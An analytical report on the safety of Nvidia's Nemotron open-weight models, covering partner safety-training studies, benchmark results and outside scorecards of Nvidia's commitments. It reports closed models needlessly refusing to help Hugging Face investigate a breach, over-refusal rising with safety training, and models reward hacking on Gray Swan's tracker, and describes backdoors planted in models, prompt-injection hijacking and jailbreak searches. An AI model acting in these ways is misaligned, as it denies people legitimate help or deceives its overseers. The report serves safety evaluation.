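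The guide probably emphasizes this because of its audience. Microsoft's Michael Scovetta told Help Net Security that companies need to understand what they are using a model for and what could go wrong in that context. A bank that runs Nemotron worries about leaked records and inflated computing bills, not about what someone else does with another copy of the weights.

The guide warns that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its protections while leaving its skills intact. It therefore tells companies to "establish provenance before behavior", which means checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that a file is the one the developer published.

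Help Net Security gives two examples of what could otherwise go wrong. The security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to hide a backdoor in one of Alibaba's Qwen models, which then revealed a project's passwords when triggered. Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A company could run every test in the taxonomy on such a model and never activate the backdoor. The results below therefore apply only to the files the testers used. Someone who downloads a converted copy of Nemotron from a third party can't assume it behaves the same way.

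### The Open Secure AI Alliance and Model Risk Bench

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Nvidia, as quoted in Engadget's *NVIDIA launches 'Open Secure AI Alliance' initiative to improve cyber defense*, Hugging Face first tried to use closed models to investigate, but they refused because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers to review more than 17,000 of the intruders' actions.

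Alliance members share security tools, such as ways to verify an agent's identity and a file format for weights that can't carry malicious code. Engadget counts 27 founding members, while The Indian Express' *What is Open Secure AI Alliance?* reports more than 35 partners at the launch. The group includes Microsoft, IBM and Cisco, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. The Linux Foundation took over the Alliance in September.

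The Alliance also wants regulators to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities" and opposes broad restrictions on them. Avcioglu (2026) reports in *Nvidia, tech leaders launch open alliance to strengthen AI security* that Nvidia acknowledged people could modify open models to remove safeguards, but argued that closed systems carry similar risks. The Hugging Face case is good evidence that a needless refusal can do real damage, but the model that helped came from another developer, so the case is weak evidence for Nemotron's safety.

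Nvidia and Alliance partners then built Model Risk Bench, which Nvidia announced on 1 December. It is a collection of tools and doesn't give each model one overall score. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026) describes a combination of shared risk definitions, tests and targeted post-training. A company would use it roughly like this:

1. Choose the risks in the taxonomy that matter for its application.
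2. Test a model for them, using both harmful requests and legitimate ones.
3. Train the model further where it did badly.
4. Repeat the tests to see whether the training worked and whether the model now refuses too much.

IT之家's *助力 AI 管控* reports that Nvidia's partner Cisco contributed models and tools for code security, personal data and checks on agents' tool calls. Goodfire is working with Nvidia on software that detects harmful intent by reading a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The software might catch a dangerous request that the model fails to refuse, but users can leave it out.

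### Scale's test of dangerous requests

Scale AI, which supplies training data and sells post-training services, ran the most detailed of the partner studies. In *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026), the company tested Nemotron models on four of the taxonomy's risks and tried to improve them on three.

Scale tested for adversarial misuse with its own benchmark, FORTRESS. It has 500 public prompts that make dangerous requests, each paired with a similar but harmless one. The prompts cover weapons of mass destruction and explosives, political violence, and crime. For example, an intelligence analyst might ask a model to summarise public reports of an accident at a chemical plant, then ask how to cause one and claim it is for a training exercise. The model should answer the first request and decline the second.

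In *FORTRESS*, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues give each dangerous prompt its own list of four to seven yes-or-no questions about what a harmful answer would contain. Language models use the list to judge the reply, which produces an average risk score out of 100. A second score measures how often the tested model refuses harmless prompts that resemble the dangerous ones.

The table shows Scale's results for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning beside the older scores in Knight and colleagues' paper. Lower scores are better in both columns. "Thinking" means the model reasons before it answers.

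| Model | Weights | Risk score | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Open | 78.1 | 0.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 66.3 | 1.4 |
| Lightning as released, thinking off | Open | 56.4 | – |
| Lightning after training, thinking off | Open | 38.1 | – |
| Lightning as released, thinking on | Open | 25.8 | 8.0 |
| o1 | Closed | 21.7 | 5.2 |
| Lightning after training, thinking on | Open | 15.3 | 12.5 |
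| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Closed | 14.1 | 21.8 |

The comparison models are long out of date, and Scale may have changed its judges since, so the table gives only a rough idea of where Lightning stands. Scale AI's *Scale and NVIDIA Make Open Models Mission-Ready* (2026) makes a more current comparison. It claims, without giving figures, that the unmodified Lightning and Super VL give fewer harmful replies than DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM 5.3 Flash. If the claim is right, Nvidia's own safety training is better than that of some close competitors, at least for requests like these.

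Scale first trained Lightning to imitate good answers to dangerous, borderline and harmless prompts. This cut the risk score from 25.8 to 20.8, about half of the total improvement, without adding refusals. Further training, including a method that teaches the model to prefer the better of two answers, reduced the score to 15.3 but raised needless refusals from 8.0% to 12.5%, or about 45 more refusals per 1,000 harmless requests on sensitive subjects.

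Turning thinking on or off changes Lightning's safety score more than Scale's training does, so a single score would hide the difference. With thinking off, even the trained model scores 38.1, worse than the 25.8 that Nvidia's original model gets with thinking on. Companies have a good reason to switch thinking off, because reasoning uses extra tokens and Nvidia advertises Lightning for large volumes of routine requests.

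The same team at Scale built the safety training data and helped write FORTRESS. The model may therefore have learned to recognise how that team phrases a dangerous request, and an attacker who writes differently could succeed more often. A test by another organisation would show how much of the improvement holds for requests phrased by other people.

FORTRESS also doesn't measure dangerous capabilities. Scale AI's *Fortress* itself distinguishes the benchmark from knowledge tests such as WMDP.

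### Profiling, wasted tokens and missing facts

Scale's second study covers profiling, in which a model sorts people by traits it has guessed. For example, a company might ask a model to rank job applicants by interview score, a legitimate task, but also to mark the ones who are probably foreign-born. Scale wrote 260 requests of this kind and paired each with a lawful version of the same task without the profiling. Nemotron 3.5 Bolt, as Nvidia released it, declined only 8% of the profiling requests.

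Scale then trained Bolt with reinforcement learning, using Nvidia's free software. After training, Bolt declined 59% and still completed 99.8% of the lawful twins. In two areas outside the training data, tenant screening and enforcement, it declined 54%. The 54% figure is more useful to a company whose problem Scale didn't anticipate, and it means the improved model still carries out nearly half of such requests.

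The training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186 in computing. That figure excludes the work of writing the requests, designing the rewards and checking the results, which almost certainly cost far more, but the next developer can reuse much of the method. As side effects, the model refused a few more requests on one test of harmless requests and left a few more questions unanswered on a test of bias.

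The third risk is excessive token generation. An attacker plants a pointless task in an email or support ticket, and an agent that reads the message wastes computing time on the task. Bolt ignored 47% of these decoys when it was released and 93% after further training. Scale says the cost of running the model fell by more than 70%. That figure presumably comes from tests that contained decoys, so customers who rarely encounter them would save much less.

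For overreliance, the fourth risk, Scale measured Lightning's behavior but reports no training result. When a question lacked a necessary fact, the model pointed this out 86% of the time with thinking on and 37% with thinking off. Scale considers the 86% rate close to that of frontier models.

The scores before training are the most informative about Nvidia because they describe the version people download. They aren't a fair sample of Nemotron's behaviour, though, because Scale was looking for weaknesses and picked areas where open models had done badly or where no public test existed. Scale also sells the remedy for those weaknesses, so a poor score before training and a good one afterwards are good advertising for it. But it also had a reason not to embarrass Nvidia, because it was presenting the results at Nvidia's conference.

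### The Inflection and AI21 studies

Two other companies retrained Nemotron with help from Alice, which sells data about attacks and abuse. Both results come from a press release by Alice and include far less detail than Scale's.

Inflection AI fine-tuned Nemotron 3 Super for Pi, its conversational assistant. It was more concerned about long conversations in which a model keeps agreeing with a lonely user or encourages an unhealthy attachment than about single harmful requests. Alice created more than 20 personas, some vulnerable and some manipulative, and used them in multi-turn conversations. After Inflection trained on the resulting data, Pi's "alignment score" rose by 30% and needless refusals stayed at 1.6%. Alice doesn't define the score or say whether the 30% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

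Ordinary content-safety tests would mostly miss this problem because each reply can look kind and harmless. The study therefore tests something useful that Nvidia's model cards don't cover. But without Nemotron 3 Super's starting score, the study doesn't show how the model behaved at release.

AI21 trained Nemotron 3.5 Super VL to resist prompt injection, using simulated environments from Alice that reward an agent for both ignoring injected instructions and finishing its real task. The model's resistance rose by 41 points, to a level that Alice describes as competitive with GPT-6.1 Sol.

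Alice gives no baseline here either, but if resistance is a percentage, a 41-point gain means the unmodified Super VL started at 59% or lower, so it followed at least 41% of the injected instructions in Alice's test. Alice also built its environments both to train the model and to test it, so the gain could be smaller against attacks that Alice didn't think of.

### Gray Swan's tests of the unmodified model

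Gray Swan, a security company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University, published a result for the unmodified Super VL. Its Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched on the same day as Model Risk Bench, compares open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, which relies on reporting by TechCrunch, gives the most detail. The figure for Kimi comes from Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. Reward hacking means cheating to get a high score without doing the task. A dash means that neither outlet gives a figure.

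| Model | Weights | Compromised by prompt injection | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | Closed | 2.3% | – |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Closed | 2.5% | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Closed | – | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Closed | Slightly above Gemini 4 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | Slightly above Gemini 4 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | Closed | – | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Closed | – | 62.8% |
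| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Open | 64.7% | Kimi's developer among the worst |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL | Open | 94.3% | Nvidia among the worst |

Super VL was the most vulnerable model to prompt injection. The percentages count a model as compromised if any of up to 15 attacks works, so they are higher than the success rate of a single attack. If every attack were equally strong and independent of the others, the single-attack rate *p* would satisfy:

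1 − (1 − *p*)^15 = 0.943

This gives about 17% for Super VL, 7% for Kimi and 0.15% for Gemini 4 Argon. On these assumptions, an attacker who sends four malicious emails to a Super VL agent has a slightly better than even chance of taking it over. The attacker would need to send about 450 to have the same chance against Argon. These numbers are only a rough guide, because real attacks vary in strength and attackers learn from failures, but the difference is large.

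Open weights alone can't explain a score of 94.3%, because Kimi is also open and did much better. Nvidia's training may be part of the reason, since none of the specialised teachers it lists for 3.5 Super is for safety. AI21's result suggests the weakness can be fixed. Until somebody fixes it in the version a company uses, that company has especially good reason to follow the advice of Nvidia's red team and put the main defences outside the model.

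Nvidia has ties to this test too, but they are weaker than in the partner studies. Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for its public evaluations itself, fully controls what it publishes and has a policy against conflicts of interest. But it developed 12 of the 17 benchmarks with Nvidia, to support Model Risk Bench. It lists prompt injection and reward hacking separately from those 12. Gray Swan also published a table that ranks Nvidia's newest large model last, which suggests that the partnership did not make it reluctant to criticise Nvidia. Independent researchers also have reason to take Gray Swan's methods seriously, because NIST, the American standards institute, reports that its AI centre and Britain's AI Security Institute worked with the company on a study of a large public contest in hijacking agents.

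The tracker also covers chemical and biological risks, again outside the 12 benchmarks for enterprises. Gray Swan says this part assesses capabilities that could contribute to harmful applications. If so, it is closer to a dangerous-capability evaluation than anything in Nvidia's main evaluation suites. However, the general finding in iAfrica's report is that safeguards weaken when an attacker keeps trying. Neither news report gives a Nemotron score for this category.

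### Other independent yardsticks

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index compares open and closed models, and Infosecurity Magazine reports that it now incorporates the taxonomy by Nvidia and Microsoft. It tests both harmful and legitimate requests, so a developer can't score well just by making a model refuse more. Artificial Analysis runs the index, but Nvidia and Microsoft, which both release models, helped decide which risks it should measure. A shared taxonomy makes results easier to compare, but tests that rely on it also share its omissions. If its 30 types leave out loss of control, a model could lead an index built on them without anyone having tested it for that risk.

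FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, tests for risks closer to those in frontier safety frameworks. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes its tests of safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. FAR.AI collected more than 60 known jailbreak techniques and combined them into 1,500 attacks on each model. It looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI spent more than $14,200 each on Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol without finding any.

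The four leading models that FAR.AI tested in July were all closed. A similar test of Nemotron would show how well it resists jailbreaks by someone who can only chat with it, such as an employee using a company's assistant. How hard the model is to jailbreak matters much less when someone has downloaded the weights.

### If safety training is cheap to add, is it cheap to remove?

The partner studies suggest that a skilled team can quickly improve particular safety behaviours of a Nemotron model, with little computing and little loss of ability. But anyone with the weights can also train the model to behave less safely. Scale spent $186 on computing to make Bolt decline more profiling requests, and there is no reason to think that making it decline fewer would cost more. It could well cost less, because only one person has to do the training and everyone else can download the result.

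How much this objection matters depends on who wants the model to misbehave.

| Behaviour | Who wants it | Can they undo the training? |
|---|---|---|
| Following hidden instructions | An outside attacker | No, unless they can tamper with the deployed model |
| Wasting tokens on decoys | An outside attacker | No, for the same reason |
| Ignoring a missing fact | Nobody | They have no reason to |
| Profiling job applicants | An employee, or the company itself | The company can; an employee usually can't |
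| Helping with a weapon | A malicious user | Yes, if they run their own copy |

The objection is weak for training that teaches a model to resist prompt injection. Someone who sends a malicious email to a bank's agent doesn't have the bank's copy of the weights, and the bank doesn't want to weaken the training. Because this training protects the model's owner from other people, it can last as long as the owner keeps the model.

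This objection is much stronger against FORTRESS. Scale's lower risk score is useful for the analyst on a closed network, where the agency controls the weights and there may be no outside filter to catch a bad request, but it is almost no help against a criminal with a private copy of Lightning. Scale's own work shows how easily such a person could also add skills, since it trained Lightning into a web-research agent that scores 7 to 11 points higher than Nvidia's version on four benchmarks. None of the partners' published results measures how much harm someone could do with the weights after such training.

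The low cost also makes Nvidia's defaults harder to defend. No honest customer wants an agent that obeys strangers' hidden instructions, though customers may want different rules on violence in fiction. According to iAfrica, Zico Kolter of Gray Swan told TechCrunch that people who host an open model themselves want to know it has "reasonable alignment built in". Many of them won't have engineers like AI21's or data like Alice's.

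Nvidia may find this harder than the separate studies suggest. Each partner trained for one or two risks at a time, and nobody has shown that the improvements last when a developer combines them in one model. Scale's later stages of training on FORTRESS made Lightning refuse more harmless requests, and repeating that trade-off across 30 types of risk could produce a model that few people would want to use. Prompt injection would be the sensible place to start, because Alice's environments reward an agent for completing its legitimate task as well as for ignoring the attack.

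## How outside scorers rate Nvidia's pledges, policies and transparency

Scale AI, Gray Swan and others tested how Nemotron models behave. Other outsiders score the companies that make the models, mostly by checking their documents against a list. University researchers scored 16 companies on the White House commitments, which Nvidia signed in 2023. SaferAI, an organisation that studies how companies manage AI risk, scored the frontier safety frameworks of 12 companies. Nvidia came joint eighth in both.

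### The scorecard for the White House commitments

The commitments are too vague to score directly, so Wang and colleagues split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The commitment on model weights, for example, became three indicators: whether the company keeps the weights in a secure environment, has a programme to detect insider threats, and limits access to staff who need it. A company got a point only if its own published documents showed that it met the indicator. The researchers accepted evidence up to 31 December 2024 and ignored leaks, news reports and outside analysis. If an indicator concerned a particular model, they looked at the company's flagship, which for Nvidia was Nemotron-4 340B.

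Nvidia got 15 points, or 50.0%. In the shorter conference version of the paper, Wang and colleagues report a mean score of 53.3%, with OpenAI highest at 83.3% and Apple lowest at 13.3%. Nvidia tied with Salesforce for eighth place. Of the eight companies that signed in September 2023, only IBM scored higher.

| Commitment | Nvidia met | Nvidia missed | Score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | Internal; external | Coverage of every listed risk | 67% | 35% |
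| Information sharing | Membership of a forum | Sharing with companies; sharing with governments; a forum that shares information on risks | 25% | 50% |
| Security of weights | – | Secure environment; insider-threat programme; limited access | 0% | 17% |
| Outside reports of flaws | – | Bounties, contests or prizes; AI systems in an existing bug bounty | 0% | 34% |
| Marking of AI content | Audio; visual content; detection tool; work on standards | – | 100% | 92% |
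| Public reporting | Capabilities; limitations; appropriate uses; inappropriate uses; societal risks; adversarial tests | Safety evaluations | 86% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | AI safety research | Trust and safety team; privacy; child protection | 25% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | Research on such problems | Education and training; public understanding of AI | 33% | 35% |

Nvidia's most impressive result is its 86% for public reporting. Only Anthropic did better, while OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft each got 71%. Public reporting is also the only commitment under which the companies promised to publish anything, so it is the fairest one to judge from public documents. Nvidia lost only one point, because the technical report on Nemotron-4 340B included safety results but none for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. The main evaluation suites for Nemotron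 3 Ultra and 3.5 Super also omit these risks.

Nvidia missed some points that almost no other company earned. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red teaming covered all the risks in the commitments, and only they had a standing arrangement to share non-public information with the government. No company earned the point for helping citizens understand AI. Nvidia did worse than its peers mainly on sharing information with other companies, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and researching societal risks.

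### How solid the 50% is

Nvidia got all four points by default for marking AI content, because its flagship models didn't generate sound or images. Without those four indicators, it would score 11 out of 26, or 42%, and the average would fall to about 47%. Leaving out only the three indicators on weight security, which are a poor fit for a company that gives its weights away, would raise Nvidia's score to 56%. Leaving out both groups would make it 48%.

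The point for external red teaming is also generous. Nvidia got it for taking part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge at DEF CON in 2023, well before it released Nemotron-4 340B, so the hackers can't have tested the model the researchers based the score on.

Two researchers scored each indicator separately, then discussed any disagreement with the rest of the group. At first they agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6%. Since about half of all the final answers were yes, two people answering at random would agree about half the time. The scorers therefore got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement:

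(75.6 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.51

Wang and colleagues call the agreement substantial and say the vague wording of the commitments is a main cause of the disputes. Nvidia scored one point below the mean, a difference that means very little. The ten-point gap between Nvidia and OpenAI is much harder to attribute to borderline judgements.

Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. The average for weight security is 17% in one version of the paper and both 17% and 22.9% in the other. The difference probably comes from how Palantir is scored. Palantir's detailed table shows all three points, awarded by default because it isn't a frontier developer, but the summary lists it among the eleven companies with 0%. Counting Palantir at 100% raises the average from 16.7% to 22.9%. Salesforce's score has a similar problem, as its detailed table has 16 ticks, which would put it ahead of Nvidia.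 Nvidia's score is 15 points throughout.

A new scoring in late 2026 would probably change a few of Nvidia's answers. Nvidia could gain the point for child protection, which Adobe got for checking content against known abuse material, because it now describes similar filtering of the training data for Cosmos 3. But it could lose the point for adversarial tests, which it got for publishing red-teaming results for Nemotron-4 340B, because the main evaluation suites for its newer language models have no such results. If scorers treated Cosmos as a flagship, Nvidia would also lose its default points for content marking and would have to show how it watermarks video.

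### SaferAI's ratings of the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study for SaferAI, scores the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each framework gets a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, and a firm promise scores higher than a statement that the company "may consider" something. The criteria fall into four areas, which count equally towards the overall score.

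| Area | Nvidia | Nvidia's rank | Median | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 14% | 7th | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 11% | 10th | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) |
| Treating risks | 14% | 8th | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) |
| Governance | 23% | 5th | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) |
| Overall | 16% | Joint 8th | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) |

All of these scores are low because SaferAI compares a young field with industries that have managed serious risks for decades. Nvidia's 16% is close to the middle of a group that SaferAI considers weak. Anthropic's leading score is for a version of its policy that the company replaced in February 2026.

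Nvidia scores worst on risk analysis, even though its framework has a formula for scoring hazards. SaferAI wants a company to decide how much risk it will accept, choose a measurable sign of danger, and set how strong its safeguards must be once a model shows that sign. For an open-weight model, such a rule might be that Nvidia won't release the weights if a version without refusals can solve more than half of a set of laboratory problems about dangerous pathogens. Nvidia's framework doesn't connect any hazard score to a decision like this.

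Some of SaferAI's findings on individual criteria match gaps in Nvidia's framework closely:

- No company scored above 10% on finding kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet. Nvidia's framework does mention that it may test for "emerging risks", but Stelling and colleagues found no company with an explicit plan to look for them.
- Only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they left a risk out. One such omission in Nvidia's framework is autonomy.
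- Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate. Nvidia doesn't give the maximum permissible harm for any of its model-risk levels.

Nvidia does better on governance, where it scores above the median and ahead of Meta (15%) and Google DeepMind (11%). Its approval process, which runs from the engineering team up to an independent committee, may have helped. But only Anthropic scored above 25% for having an executive in charge of risk, and only OpenAI and Naver scored above 25% for having a board risk committee. Nvidia's governance score should rise if it sets up the board committee and outside auditor that the White House Accord calls for and writes them into its framework. SaferAI scores only the frameworks, so describing them in a press release alone would not count.

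Small differences between companies' scores shouldn't carry much weight. One researcher first scored three of the areas and another scored governance, then two more reviewed all the scores. Some governance scores in the paper's discussion also differ from those in its main table, such as 42% instead of 38% for G42. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall. The researchers disclose this, but SaferAI's help makes G42 a slightly awkward example of what a smaller developer can achieve.

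### SaferAI's scores beside METR's count

METR didn't grade the twelve frameworks, but counting how many of its nine elements each one contains gives a rough second ranking.

| Company | METR's elements (of 9) | SaferAI's overall score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 34% |
| OpenAI | 9 | 33% |
| G42 | 9 | 24% |
| Meta | 9 | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 9 | 20% |
| Microsoft | 9 | 18% |
| Amazon | 8 | 18% |
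| Magic | 7 | 11% |
| xAI | 6 | 16% |
| Nvidia | 5 | 16% |
| Naver | 5 | 10% |
| Cohere | 4 | 8% |

The two rankings broadly agree, which suggests that SaferAI's results don't depend much on its unusually demanding criteria. Nvidia does somewhat better with SaferAI than you'd expect from METR's count, scoring above Magic even though METR found two fewer elements in Nvidia's framework. The agreement makes it more likely that Nvidia's framework is less thorough than most, but it isn't independent evidence about how Nvidia tests its models, because both organisations read the same documents.

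METR also notes that Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks emphasise risks in particular domains rather than focusing solely on catastrophic ones, a difference that a count can't capture. A framework designed for both shop cameras and language models will have passages that score no points on a checklist for catastrophic risk.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies, but not Nvidia. The Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts then give each company grades from A to F. In the July edition, Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D-. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

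The Institute describes the nine companies in the index as leading AI companies. Readers can't infer from Nvidia's absence whether it would have failed, whether its models are harmless, or whether the experts would have placed it nearer to Meta or to Mistral. Publishing model weights doesn't exclude a company from the index, since DeepSeek and Alibaba both publish theirs and are included.

The criteria give some idea of how Nvidia might do. The part on safety frameworks uses the same four headings as SaferAI. xAI, which SaferAI gave the same overall score as Nvidia, got a D for its framework, and DeepSeek got an F for having none. The comparison is rough because xAI has updated its framework since SaferAI scored it.

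The part on risk assessment would probably be harder for Nvidia because it covers what companies have done rather than what they have promised. It includes dangerous-capability evaluations, the effort testers put into elicitation, trials of how much a model helps people, and outside testing before release. Nvidia has published very little on any of these for Nemotron. The Future of Life Institute also sends companies a survey where they can describe work missing from their public documents. Five of the nine companies responded. Nvidia could use such a survey to disclose any tests it runs but hasn't published.

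Even if the Institute had included Nvidia in July, the grade would not have covered Ultra, the company's largest model. The Institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and Nvidia released Ultra the next day.

### Credit for open data and training methods

None of these scorers gives Nvidia much credit for its unusual openness about training data and methods. Neither Wang and colleagues' 30 indicators nor METR's nine elements cover training data, and SaferAI scores only what a company writes in its framework.

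The Foundation Model Transparency Index is broader than the White House scorecard, whose method it inspired. According to Wang and colleagues, it scores developers every year on 100 indicators covering the data and computing behind a model, the model itself and its use in society. Nvidia's releases are directly relevant to the indicators on data. The company is less open about computing, since it doesn't seem to have published the total amount used to train Ultra.

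Transparency about training also helps with safety in a limited way. Researchers can search Nvidia's data for poisoned documents or check whether the model was trained on benchmark questions. But the data doesn't show how much Ultra would help someone build a weapon. A company could therefore deserve both an excellent score for transparency and a poor one for dangerous-capability testing.

### Do the scores reward paperwork?

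Nvidia could raise both of its scores without running any new tests. Amazon got two points on the White House scorecard for belonging to the Frontier Model Forum. If Nvidia joined and got the same two points, its score would rise to 57%, above the average. On SaferAI's scale, Nvidia could go from 16% to 51% by adopting the best practice found in any framework for each criterion, which it could do largely by copying its competitors' wording.

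Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they check whether a commitment exists, not whether it is any good. A company could score well by setting a threshold so high that no dangerous model would ever reach it, or by making commitments it then ignores. They give the example of xAI, which promised in its framework to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without a model card. Companies outside the five leading developers have the highest score on 24 of the 65 criteria, perhaps because it is easy to make strict promises about models they don't have yet.

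A high score can therefore be misleading, but a low score is more informative because it usually means the company has promised little that anyone could hold it to. If Nvidia's framework said that a certain test result would stop a release, an engineer who got that result could cite the rule. At present the engineer would have to persuade a manager or a committee. The Seoul commitments were also largely a promise to publish a framework with certain contents, so a scorer who reads the framework is checking something Nvidia pledged.

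California's SB 53 penalizes covered developers for breaking their frameworks, which gives them a reason to keep their promises but also to make fewer of them. SaferAI gives lower marks for discretionary language, which encourages firmer promises.

### What silence can hide

Nvidia's model weights could be secure despite its 0% score for weight security. Wang and colleagues note that Nvidia sells related security services but doesn't clearly disclose that it uses them for its own models. Nvidia sells software for detecting insider threats, so it probably has some protection against them itself. It may also have good reasons not to publish details that could help thieves.

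A company's silence about a practice is stronger evidence that it lacks the practice when most companies that have it publish it. Suppose that half of all companies have a certain practice. If 80% of those publish it, then out of 100 companies, 40 will publish it, 10 will have it but not publish it, and 50 won't have it. A silent company then has a 17% chance of having the practice (10 out of 60). If only 20% publish it, the chance is 44% (40 out of 90), slightly below the 50% for all companies.

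Eleven of the 16 companies got no points for weight security, though most of them probably have some protection in place. Silence about dangerous-capability evaluations is more worrying, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon all publish results from such tests, and a company that has found its model to be safe has good reason to say so.

Nvidia could easily explain how it has kept its promises. Wang and colleagues name eight companies that have published some account of how they meet the White House commitments, and Nvidia isn't among them. They recommend Anthropic's page as a model because it lists every commitment with the company's actions beside it. They sometimes disagreed with claims in other companies' accounts, but they could at least identify and check them.

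### Do the standards suit a supplier of open models?

Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for giving the same commitments to companies with very different businesses. They say, for example, that the commitment on weight security poorly suits companies that mostly don't develop models. Nvidia does develop models, but it protects their weights only until it publishes them, so long-term weight security matters less for Nvidia than for Anthropic. SaferAI's risk-treatment category has a similar problem because it includes filtering what users send and receive and monitoring how they use the model. Nvidia can't impose either on a downloaded copy.

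The mismatch probably doesn't explain most of Nvidia's low scores, because other open-weight developers should then do just as badly. Wang and colleagues scored Meta on Llama 3.3, which is also open. Meta also got 0% for weight security, but it met 20 of the 30 indicators.

| Commitment | Meta's points | Nvidia's points |
|---|---|---|
| Red teaming | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Information sharing | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
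| Security of weights | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Outside reports of flaws | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Marking of AI content | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Public reporting | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| Research on societal risks | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

Nvidia could still release open weights and earn the points that Meta received and it did not. It could pay people who find flaws in Nemotron, share information on risks with other developers or do more to protect children.

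Much the same is true of SaferAI's criteria. Meta scored 23% on identifying risks, compared with Nvidia's 14%. Meta also had the highest risk-modelling score of any company (41%), because it describes specific routes by which a model could contribute to a catastrophe. An open-weight developer needs such modelling at least as much as a closed one, because it can't add safeguards later for risks it overlooked.

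Nvidia has a better argument that the criteria are disproportionate, since SaferAI applies all 65 equally to OpenAI and to companies with much weaker models. But a company can set lighter requirements for weak models and still specify what it will do once it has a stronger one, as G42 and Magic do in their frameworks.

A scorecard designed for open-weight developers would replace the questions about monitoring users with questions about what the developer did before release. These could cover whether the developer tested a version of the model trained not to refuse requests, whether outsiders tested that version too, and what result would have led the developer to withhold the weights. OpenAI would score well on the first question for its study of gpt-oss, while Nvidia has published nothing comparable for Nemotron. The scorecard should also give points for data that outsiders can inspect,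 and Nvidia would do better than most on that measure.
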